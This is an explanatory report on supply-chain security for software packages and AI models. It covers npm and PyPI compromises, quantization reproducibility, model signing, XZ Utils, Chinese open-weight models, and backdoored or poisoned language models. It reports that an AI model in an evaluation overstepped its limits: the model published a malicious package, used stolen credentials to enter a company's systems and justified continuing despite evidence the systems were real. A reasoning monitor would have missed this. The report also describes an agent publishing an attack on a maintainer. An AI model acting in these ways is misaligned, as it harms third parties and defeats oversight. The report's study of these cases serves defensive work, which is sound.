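Other apparent evidence of origin was much weaker. The malicious packages fetched code from an address under TanStack's official repository. SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026) concluded that the attacker must have had write access to that repository. TanStack instead traced the code to a fork, the attacker's own copy of the repository. GitHub can serve a fork's code through the original repository's address. TanStack's explanation is more convincing because anyone can fork a public repository. The attacker also entered "claude" as the author of a malicious commit,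 which required no connection with Anthropic's model.

Attackers used the method again in August, publishing ten malicious versions of a code-generation package, all with valid provenance, according to Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026). Mascellino's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026) reports another compromised package with valid provenance in September. Trusted Publishing can also have flaws of its own. Adebayo describes one that Bloom Security found in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (2026). An organisation that automatically approves anything with a valid attestation would have let in all these malicious versions.

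### Why Mistral's Python package was different

The campaign reached more than 170 npm packages and two on PyPI, including the libraries that developers use to call Mistral AI's models. The attacker uploaded Mistral's malicious Python release by bypassing the normal release process, which uses PyPI's version of Trusted Publishing. That process was not hijacked, although news reports often describe the Mistral and TanStack compromises together. GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026) states that version 2.4.6 had no matching tag, commit or workflow run in Mistral's repository. SafeDep could not establish where the attacker got the PyPI credentials.

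Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026) reports that the investigation found one affected developer device and no impact on the company's wider infrastructure. The Python package stole credentials when a program on Linux imported it. The nine malicious npm versions could not run their payload because their setup script looked for a file that did not exist. The Python package and the npm versions were each available for roughly three hours.

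Checking that the release came from the official workflow would have revealed the problem with Mistral's Python package, because no workflow had run, but it would have given false reassurance about TanStack. Even without an attestation, an engineer could have seen that version 2.4.6 was missing from Mistral's public repository. Looking for the version there takes about a minute and is worth doing before an urgent update, though some legitimate projects do not tag every release.

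### From signed weights to the file that runs

As another defence against a hijacked build, SLSA suggests that independent parties build the same source on their own machines and compare the results. A poisoned cache at the original builder would not affect their builds. As noted earlier, this does not work for training a model, but it is more promising for quantization, because quantization is a calculation on existing weights.

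Quantization needs checking more than most steps because many people run a file quantized by a third party, while the laboratory's signature covers only the original weights. The third party could sign the quantized file, but *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that someone who inserted a backdoor during quantization could produce an equally valid signature. To connect the quantized file with the signed original, somebody has to repeat the quantization and get exactly the same bytes.

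Liu and Tsai checked whether publishers of GGUF model files disclose enough for outsiders to repeat the conversion. They took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 and examined one file from each of the 198 that contained a usable model file. Complete disclosure had to include the original weights, the software version, any calibration data and the build environment (such as the compiler and its settings). None of the 198 files had complete disclosure.

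No file passed, partly because of the test's design. GGUF has no field for the build environment, so no file could have passed on its metadata alone, and none of the model descriptions supplied the missing details. When the researchers ignored the environment, they could obtain the necessary source material for 148 of the 198. The result therefore reflects what publishers disclose and doesn't show whether a determined outsider could reproduce a file.

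A second experiment tested that directly on four of the repositories. Using only the information publishers had disclosed, the researchers reproduced none of the files in a popular 4-bit format. After they supplied two missing settings, seven of eight quantized files matched byte for byte on x86 processors, and five of eight on ARM processors.

One missing setting was the exact recipe for each part of the model, which mattered for models with a hybrid design. The other controlled how the compiler rounds. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. The product is 5.6088. If the computer rounds this to 5.61 before subtracting, the answer is 0.01. If it rounds only at the end, the answer is 0.0088. Such differences can change the scale the program chooses for a block of weights, and therefore the bytes it stores.

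The remedy looks easy to apply. One compiler setting produced identical files on all the platforms tested and raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by only 0.06%. Publishers would also have to supply their calibration data, because the researchers could not recreate it exactly. Some older files may remain unverifiable, since one from an earlier version of the software did not match even with the extra settings.

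Accepting a near match would be easier but much less secure. In Liu and Tsai's tests, scattered changes to as many as 0.2% of the weights, or 16 million in a model with eight billion, could pass as ordinary rounding differences. Their statistical test did not detect a targeted change to the part of the model that represents words at all.

They therefore propose that whoever converts a model should sign a manifest that links the new file to:

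- the hash of the original weights;
- the quantization recipe;
- the calibration data;
- the build environment;
- the tokenizer, chat template and other metadata.

Anyone could then repeat the conversion and compare hashes. A match would show that nobody had tampered with the conversion, but not that the original weights were trustworthy. The rounding attack described earlier would pass this check, because the attacker prepares the original weights and the conversion is done correctly.

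More simply, the shop can download the signed original and quantize it on its own machine. This takes more storage and some computing time, but the shop no longer has to trust a stranger's conversion. It should still record the settings so it can repeat the process later.

### Templates and settings outside the signature

A signature that covers only the weights leaves much of a chatbot's behaviour unprotected. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) shows that altered templates and configuration files can change what users receive without any change to the weights. The publisher can avoid part of this problem by signing the whole model folder. The shop can rely on the hashes in its inventory for the files it adds itself, such as the chatbot's instructions.

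### Whether every model should have a signature

The best argument for signing every model is that users would no longer have to trust a hub's assurances about its files. If the maker of chat-8b had signed its files before uploading them, the shop could have confirmed within minutes of hearing about July's break-in at Hugging Face that its copy was unaltered.

This benefit grows as more publishers sign their models. While most models are unsigned, an attacker can replace a signed model with an unsigned one and few users will find that odd. If nearly every model were signed, a missing signature would be a good reason not to use the model. Signing also makes the log more useful, because publishers can check it for signatures in their name that they did not make.

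The main objection to signatures is that users may take "signed" to mean "safe". A malicious publisher can also sign a file, and the signature doesn't show whether the publisher deserves trust. Hubs could reduce the confusion by showing the signer's name instead of a green tick. Signatures should be labelled carefully, but the risk of confusion is a weak reason not to have them, since an unsigned file is no safer.

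Signing has progressed further for packages than for models. npm introduced Sigstore-based attestations in 2023, and PyPI followed in 2024. For models, Kliukovkin cites NVIDIA, which signs the models in its NGC catalogue. This shows that publishers can sign models in practice, but NVIDIA is one large company with its own catalogue, so its example doesn't show that most models on public hubs are signed.

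Signature checking lags behind signing. McCann compared eight package systems and found none that combined mandatory signing by publishers, a verifiable identity for the registry, a mandatory second signature from the registry, and enforcement on the user's machine. This is a demanding standard, since McCann was proposing a system with all four. NuGet, the registry for Microsoft's .NET platform, still illustrates the gap because it supports a second signature from the registry but its installer does not enforce it by default.

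Model servers have a similar gap. KServe is a widely used platform for running models on Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines. Operators can require a valid signature on a container image before it starts. But KServe usually downloads the model's weights afterwards, from an address whose contents may change, and Kliukovkin, a KServe contributor, reports that it doesn't verify them. An add-on that Red Hat distributes can verify a model's signature, but operators have to set it up themselves. Kliukovkin has proposed a built-in check, which is still under review.

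This evidence is about defaults, and some companies surely verify models elsewhere, though there does not seem to be a reliable count of how many do. Nguyen and colleagues found no checks in the public code they studied, which supports the same conclusion, within the limits already described.

The time it takes to hash a model used to be a plausible excuse for not verifying it. Gan and Ghodsi report that hashing GPT2-XL, a small model by current standards, can take 26 seconds on an ordinary processor. But Kliukovkin found that hashing a model during the download added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, whereas a separate check afterwards added up to 53%. On a 40-minute download, those delays would be under three seconds and up to 21 minutes.

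A check at download also cannot detect later tampering. Gan and Ghodsi mention an intern who sabotaged models inside ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and argue for checking a model every time it loads. Their system computes the hashes for this check on the graphics processor, up to 269 times faster than their baseline on an ordinary processor.

The shop can pin chat-8b to the hashes of its files without waiting for signatures, but an engineer must then review and record each new version. With signatures, the server could automatically accept updates from the same publisher, which is more convenient but riskier if someone has taken over the publisher's account.

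### Finding everything a compromise touched

Provenance is especially useful after a reported attack, when an organisation needs to know what else came from the same source. The first public report of the TanStack attack named only 14 of the 42 affected packages. A company that searched for those names could have missed the other 28. If it had kept the attestations for its packages, it could have searched for everything that came from TanStack's release workflow that day.

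The period to search is longer than the six minutes in which the malware appeared. The attacker's files entered the cache at 11:29 and TanStack had cleared its caches by 21:30, so any release built from that repository in those ten hours was suspect until someone had examined it. For LiteLLM's October compromise, the period starts with the theft of the owner's token on 10 October, not with the malicious release. Users who went back to an earlier version had reason to check it too if LiteLLM had published it within that period.

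A search of attestations finds releases from a compromised build process, but it would not find Mistral's version 2.4.6, because no workflow built it. The shop therefore also needs to compare the versions in the registry with the supplier's build records and flag any version without a matching build.

A public log makes both searches more dependable. The attacker who compromised LiteLLM began deleting release records but could not have removed an entry from Sigstore's log. If publishers also sign their models, anyone could use the log to list the models a compromised account signed during the affected period. Finding models derived from those would still require the lineage in an AIBOM.

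## Judging contributors and suppliers

A valid signature shows that a release came from LiteLLM's account, but the shop still has to decide how far to trust the people behind that account. It needs to know whether a contributor is honest, whether that person still controls the account, and whether the supplier is competent and free from outside pressure. The shop needs different evidence for each question, because an honest maintainer can lose a password, and a company that guards its accounts well can still make careless mistakes or obey a government's order to change its product.

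### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that comes with almost every version of Linux. Lasse Collin maintained it for years, mostly alone and unpaid. In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending small, useful improvements. In 2022, several accounts with little other history complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and urged him to share control. Collin replied that he had limited energy, partly because of long-term mental health problems. By early 2023, Jia Tan could change the code directly and had begun to publish releases.

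In February 2024, 28 months after the first contribution, Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor. On some Linux systems, it would have let anyone with a particular secret key run commands through SSH, the standard program for remote login. Most of the malicious code was in files that looked like test data. The script that activated it was in the release archive but not in the public repository.

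Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor in late March because logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than usual. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of Debian, Fedora and other distributions, but not their main stable releases. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was, or whether the complaining accounts belonged to the same attacker.

Better login security would not have helped, because the attacker always controlled the account. Comparing the archive with the repository would have revealed the extra script, but many projects of this kind add generated files to their archives, so a hurried reviewer could easily have dismissed the difference.

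### Signs of a good reputation

Scorecard, a free tool from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), runs automatic checks on a project and scores each from 0 to 10. The checks include whether someone reviews changes before they enter the code, whether the project has been active in the past 90 days and whether it protects its main branch. These are sensible habits, but the scores don't measure the intentions of a project's members. A second maintainer who answers bug reports and reviews patches can improve a neglected project's results, and Jia Tan did that kind of work.

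Scorecard is also a weak predictor of ordinary flaws. In *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?*, Zahan and colleagues used the scores to predict how many vulnerabilities outsiders had reported in npm and PyPI packages. The scores explained only 9% to 12% of the variation. Packages with higher overall scores had more reported vulnerabilities, perhaps because people examine well-run, popular projects more closely. The study counted accidental flaws. There does not appear to be a comparable test for sabotage, and one would be difficult to run because few cases are known.

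Checking account age would have raised suspicion about Mir2k, the new account that published infected models in November, but it would have made Jia Tan, whose GitHub account was three years old, look safer. An old account may also have a new owner. In another study of npm, Zahan and colleagues found 2,818 maintainers whose email addresses used expired domains. Anyone who bought those domains could have reset the maintainers' passwords and taken over 8,494 packages. Popularity is easier to fake than account age. Researchers have identified about six million suspected fake stars on GitHub, where users star projects they like.

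In a vouching scheme, an existing member takes responsibility for a newcomer. Debian has long required its developers to have their cryptographic keys signed by existing members, who normally check identity documents first. Vouch, a tool the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto released in February 2026, lets a project refuse contributions from anyone who hasn't been vouched for, and projects can share their lists. This should stop much careless or automated spam. But when a member vouches for someone because of their useful patches, as Collin could honestly have done for Jia Tan in 2023, the vouch adds no evidence beyond the patches themselves.

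### Why reputation fails against a patient attacker

Bayes' rule shows how much a reputation check should change someone's mind. In its odds form, it is:

odds after the check = odds before × (chance that an honest person passes ÷ chance that an attacker passes)

Suppose a check looks for useful work, and 95% of honest contributors pass it. Only 5% of opportunists pass, because they want quick access and do little to earn it. An honest contributor is then 19 times as likely to pass as an opportunist, so passing helps to tell them apart. But a patient attacker does the useful work and passes 90% of the time. An honest contributor is only about 1.06 times as likely to pass as that attacker, so passing is almost no help in distinguishing them.

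The effect is easier to see with 1,000 invented people who want permission to publish releases.

| Group | Before the check | Chance of passing | Expected number who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 990 | 95% | 940.5 |
| Opportunists | 5 | 5% | 0.25 |
| Patient attackers | 5 | 90% | 4.5 |

The check removes nearly all the opportunists but barely changes the share of patient attackers, which is 0.50% among applicants and 0.48% among those who pass. Patient attackers make up 95% of the attackers who remain.

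More checks of the same kind hardly help. Even if ten such checks were independent, an honest contributor would be only 1.7 times as likely as a patient attacker to pass them all, and 40% of honest contributors would fail at least one. In practice the checks are not independent, because the same two years of good work improves every result.

A reputation check can still discourage attacks by making them slow, since few criminals will spend 28 months on one project. Fewer patient attackers then apply, which lowers the odds, before the check, that an applicant is an attacker. But the shop learns very little about a particular person from the fact that they passed.

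### Honest maintainers and stolen accounts

If an attacker takes over an honest maintainer's account, the account's history stays as good as it was. The likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is therefore 1 to 1, so checking the history gives no information about whether the account has been taken over.

AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* describes how attackers deceived maintainers of three npm packages and then published malicious updates. They targeted debug and chalk in September 2025 and axios, which has more than 100 million downloads a week, in March 2026. Amazon attributed these attacks, and an earlier one on the small package typo-crypto, to a group linked to North Korea. It announced this on 29 July 2026, according to MeriTalk. Amazon corrected its post on 11 August, limiting the claim about deceived maintainers to the three larger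 packages.

Amazon has "medium confidence" in the attribution, which rests on similar methods, reused code and the servers that controlled the malware. Amazon describes the motive as financial. For a company that installed axios, the clean-up is much the same whichever group was responsible. The attribution matters more for planning, because it suggests the same people tried out their methods on a little-used package a year before they attacked a very popular one.

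AWS compares these cases with XZ Utils because the attackers in all of them exploited trust that had built up over time. The remedies differ, however. A physical login key, or a phone call before a release, might have stopped the attacker who deceived the maintainer of axios. Neither would have stopped Jia Tan, who was a maintainer of XZ Utils and would have passed both checks.

Attackers can also keep a published package harmless until it is widely used. Amazon has seen packages that fetch part of the code they run from elsewhere, as the script in the fake OpenAI model did. Every installed copy may therefore become malicious without a new release. The shop's earlier review, though accurate when it was done, would no longer describe what the package does.

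### AI agents as contributors

AI agents make it easier to build a good reputation. Amazon warns that attackers can now generate convincing documentation, plausible code histories and entire maintainer identities. Suppose an honest contributor has a 95% chance of passing a check and an opportunist has a 5% chance. If AI raised the opportunist's chance to 50%, the honest contributor would go from being 19 times as likely to pass to less than twice as likely.

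Agents can also add to the pressure on volunteers. In February 2026, an agent published an article attacking Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the plotting library Matplotlib, after he rejected a code change it had proposed. An attacker with hundreds of agents could repeat the campaign against Collin on many projects at once.

An agent can do harm that its operator didn't intend. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its model Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious Python package on PyPI during a test of its hacking skills. Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The package was available for about an hour before PyPI's automatic defences removed it, and it ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages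 to look for malware. The model obtained that company's credentials and used them to enter more of its systems.

On 30 July, Anthropic described this and two similar incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, a judgement it later withdrew. In a fuller assessment, Anthropic reran the model from points in the original record and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had acted recklessly.

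A simulated version of the exercise produced severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of runs with Mythos 5 and 30% with two newer models. Anthropic is unsure how well these figures apply to real systems and thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. The assessment also found that one monitor, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the PyPI incident because that reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. An agent's explanation of its own work is therefore weak evidence that the work is safe.

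SC Media reported that OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face in July and ran code on 41 dataset-processing machines. Hugging Face reported no evidence that anyone had altered public models.

An agent's track record is also less reliable because the operator can replace the model behind an account overnight, so a reputation that one model earned may pass to another that behaves differently. A project should therefore judge the operator, and require a named person to approve anything an agent wants to publish. A named person should also approve any package an agent wants to install, because coding assistants sometimes recommend packages that do not exist, and Amazon describes attackers who register those names and wait for someone to install them.

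### The dispute over Chinese open-weight models

A company that downloads a model usually cannot inspect its maker's staff, accounts or training data. In the United States, debate about this has centred on Chinese models. On 20 November 2026, the chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published a report on American companies that use these models. The report is titled *Beijing's AI Playbook*, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

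The chairs compare the models to Huawei network equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairs argue that models will be harder to remove, because a developer can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without mentioning where it came from. They also expect the risks to grow as the models improve, since a model's behaviour may differ in ways that ordinary tests miss.

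Three companies served as case studies. Bot Mutiny reports that Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American providers' servers, including in an assistant that handles about 80,000 customer and host interactions a day. Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, built its own coding model on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that DoorDash told the committees it had deployed several families of Chinese models.

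The companies gave similar reasons for their choices: performance, cost, speed and flexibility. Airbnb's chief executive had earlier called Qwen "fast and cheap", a remark quoted in an April letter from the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China. Uren (2026) notes in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* that the committees found American models cost up to 30 times more per token through providers' online services. The committees did not compare the cost of running an open-weight model on a company's own machines. This is a large gap because private use is one of the main reasons to download a model.

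Uren calls the report's account of specific security risks "a bit handwavy", since hard-to-detect problems could exist in any AI system. The criticism is fair, but it does not settle whether such problems are more likely in a Chinese model. Both the chairs and their critics would need evidence about particular models to show this either way.

Some of the harms in the report also have little to do with who runs the model. The chairs describe break-ins at South Korean banks in which the attacker reportedly used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A bank that ran only American models would have been just as exposed. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) describes a September advisory from three US security agencies on distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. If the agencies are right, Chinese firms copied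 abilities from American models, but distillation does not put a backdoor in the new model.

The report's 12 recommendations include an American open-weight programme, systematic testing of Chinese models, and an AI bill of materials, according to Smalley (2026) in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. The chairs would also ban Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The ban would affect the shop only if it sold to the government or ran critical infrastructure. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* describes a lighter proposal, under which companies would state on their websites that they use Chinese models.

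Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* reports that China's embassy in London rejected similar accusations from the US State Department as baseless. It also quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thinks an outright ban could conflict with constitutional protection of speech because the models are freely available online. Chan and Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security thought published security findings and purchasing rules were more workable. Published findings would be more useful than a ban to the shop, which could apply them to the model it runs.

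### What tests of Chinese models have found

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, compared DeepSeek's models with American ones in September 2025. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. With a common jailbreaking technique, that model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading claims favoured by the Chinese government.

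The evaluation also found that one American model cost on average 35% less than DeepSeek's best model for a similar level of performance. A low price per token can be misleading, because a model that writes more tokens or needs more attempts may cost more per finished task.

The difference in resistance to malicious instructions matters to the shop because its customers can type anything into the chatbot. The difference probably reflects how much effort each developer put into safety training, and a careless developer in any country could produce a model that is just as vulnerable. The tested models are also more than a year old, so the shop would have to repeat the tests on the version it plans to use.

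In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 produced code with serious flaws in 19% of answers to ordinary requests, but in about 27% when the request described an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought deliberate sabotage was possible but unlikely. It suggested that training the model to follow the Chinese government's political rules had also changed its behaviour on unrelated tasks. This kind of effect is easy to miss because a standard coding test would not mention Tibet.

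NIST has identified a model from the Chinese company Zhipu as the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks to date, according to the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China. This shows that Chinese developers are catching up, but not that the model is unsafe for a company to run.

### What country of origin can show

A developer's country determines which government can pressure the developer. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work, and according to the House chairs, state funds and state-owned shareholders support leading Chinese developers. American law can also compel American providers to hand over customers' data. But a government's ability to demand a change to a model is not evidence that anyone has changed it.

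| Concern | What the country of origin adds | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A government reads the shop's data | Much for a hosted service, little for a downloaded model | Where the model runs and what connections it can make |
| Censored or slanted answers | A reason to test | Questions on relevant topics, in each language customers use |
| Weak resistance to prompt injection | Very little | The success rate of attacks on this version |
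| A hidden backdoor | A possible motive, but no evidence about the file | Control of training data, and tests of the weights |
| Loss of future versions | A good deal | Licence terms and a saved copy of the current version |

A model's country of origin can be hard to define. An American company made Cursor's coding model by further training a Chinese base model. The House chairs also argue that American firms supply data to Chinese developers and that much of the Chinese models' apparent progress came from American models. A "Chinese" or "American" label would leave out most of that history, which is another reason to record each model's lineage in an AIBOM.

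Origin is more useful for predicting future supply. Lawfare's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* reports that Beijing is considering limiting exports of open-weight models, while Washington is considering sanctioning some of their makers. The House chairs add that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. None of this would alter a file the shop has already downloaded, but the shop might not be able to get a corrected version if someone later found a flaw.

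### Hidden behaviour in weights

An honest laboratory can publish a poisoned model without knowing it. The Coalition for Secure AI describes how attackers can put malicious text on web pages and wait for a developer to collect it as training data. Researchers used to think an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, so larger models would be harder to poison.

In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added documents that taught each model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. One hundred documents did not work reliably, but about 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.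 The poisoned text made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

An attacker might need more documents to make a model write insecure code or recommend a fraudulent site than to make it produce gibberish, which is a simpler effect. The largest commercial models are also much bigger than those in the experiment. Even so, a developer has little reason to think that a large dataset protects it.

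The shop can check its own fine-tuning data more easily. If its support dataset has 50,000 conversations and 250 of them are planted, a random 1% sample (500 conversations) has about a 92% chance of including at least one planted conversation (1 − 0.99²⁵⁰). A reader would still have to recognise it as suspicious. Nobody could read 1% of the 260 billion tokens that trained the largest model in the experiment.

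*Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke et al., 2026) reports that poisoned data with little effect on small models could create a hidden backdoor once clean, contrasting examples were added. A plausible reason is that the contrast shows the model when to misbehave. Suppose every planted conversation contains the phrase "blue parcel" and recommends a fraudulent site. If clean conversations without that phrase recommend the real site, the model can learn that the phrase makes the difference. The shop therefore has to test the model it trained on the final mixture, because it cannot clear a suspicious dataset by testing it alone or make it safe by mixing it with trusted conversations.

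Further training by the shop may not remove a backdoor either. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training, especially in the largest models. Training the models against attacks that made them misbehave could teach them to recognise their trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find.

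Detection has improved since then. In February 2026, researchers at Microsoft published a scanner that looks for signs of memorised poison data and unusual patterns in how the weights respond to possible triggers. It detected 36 of 41 models that they had trained to give a fixed answer after a trigger, and found working triggers for five of six that wrote vulnerable code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. These are good results, but the researchers knew the kinds of backdoor they were looking for. An attacker could choose a more varied response or a trigger that depends on meaning instead of exact words. Thirteen models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would pass this test about one time in 18.

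If the scanner misses 12% of backdoored models and passes every clean one, then by the earlier calculation a clean model is about 8 times as likely to pass as a backdoored one. A pass would be almost no evidence against a new kind of backdoor that the scanner nearly always misses. The scanner also needs the weights, so it cannot check a hosted model.

### Re-assessing a supplier after bad news

The shop should first decide whether the news points to a compromised account or a dishonest contributor. If someone stole a token, the shop must examine releases from the period when the thief could have used it. Evidence that a trusted contributor was dishonest is worse, because everything that person ever changed becomes suspect. When the backdoor in XZ Utils was discovered, returning to the previous release would have removed the known backdoor, but Jia Tan, the contributor who planted it, had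 published that release too.

News about political pressure may not need an emergency response. Cursor told the House committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Cursor or its customers had become more likely to have to stop using Kimi, even though Cursor's copy of the model was no more dangerous than before. A planned replacement is a reasonable response to that risk.

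The number of incidents a supplier reports can be weak evidence of how careful it is. Suppose a careful supplier has a 10% chance of a serious incident each year and a careless one has a 40% chance. The shop thinks there is an 80% chance that its supplier is careful, or odds of 4 to 1. If every incident became public, one incident would reduce the odds to even. But suppose careful suppliers disclose 90% of their incidents and careless ones only 30%. The chance of a publicly reported incident is then 9% for a careful supplier and 12% for a careless one, so a reported incident reduces the odds only to 3 to 1, or 75%. A supplier with a clean public record may just be worse at finding incidents or less willing to tell its customers about them.

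The quality of the disclosure is often more informative. Anthropic's first account of the PyPI incident was too generous to its own model, which counts against the company. Its later account corrected that mistake and revealed a fourth incident, which a supplier mainly concerned with its reputation would have had reason to hide. This gives customers more reason to doubt Anthropic's early explanations than its willingness to revise them.

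Promises to improve deserve less weight than changes that customers can check. LiteLLM announced stricter release rules after March's attack and had relaxed one of them by October. The shop can write down what it relied on when it approved a supplier, such as a two-person release rule or a particular licence, and reconsider when one of them changes. A new owner should prompt the same review. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August, for example, so a customer who approved Cursor in spring had assessed it under different control.

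### When trust cannot be settled

The shop will often have to use a component before anyone can answer these questions, but it can still reduce the damage from a wrong judgement.

**Independent review.** A reviewer independent of the supplier can examine things that customers cannot see. METR, an independent evaluator, has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with wide access to transcripts and staff. A small shop cannot arrange that, but it can favour suppliers that allow such access and publish the results. For an important library, it could pay an engineer to compare each release archive with the source code, to look for the trick that hid the XZ backdoor. An AI reviewer can make this cheaper, but Amazon expects attackers to hide instructions in packages to persuade AI reviewers that malicious code is safe.

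**Several approvers.** Requiring two people to approve a release protects well against a stolen account, because the second person can ask the first whether they meant to publish it. It protects less well against hidden code. If each reviewer has a 30% chance of noticing a well-disguised backdoor and they work independently, there is a 51% chance that at least one will notice it. The chance is lower if the second reviewer assumes that the first looked carefully. An attacker with several convincing identities could also become both approvers, so at least one should be someone the project's members know offline.

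**Limiting permissions** protects the shop whether the danger comes from a dishonest contributor, a stolen account or an unknown backdoor. According to Uren, DoorDash told the House committees that it treats a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, checks files against their hashes and accepts only secure formats. Of these measures, treating the model's actions as untrusted helps most against a backdoor in the weights, because it limits what the backdoor could do. The shop can go further by blocking all outgoing connections from the model server, which would also stop a dormant package there from fetching new instructions.

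The House chairs estimate that replacing a model can take months. The shop can shorten this by keeping its fine-tuning data, its test questions and a second base model that it has already tried. This substitute should not descend from the same base as the current model, and should preferably come from a developer under a different government. The shop should run the full test set on the substitute after every major change to the chatbot, because a change to the order tool, for example, may cause it to fail.
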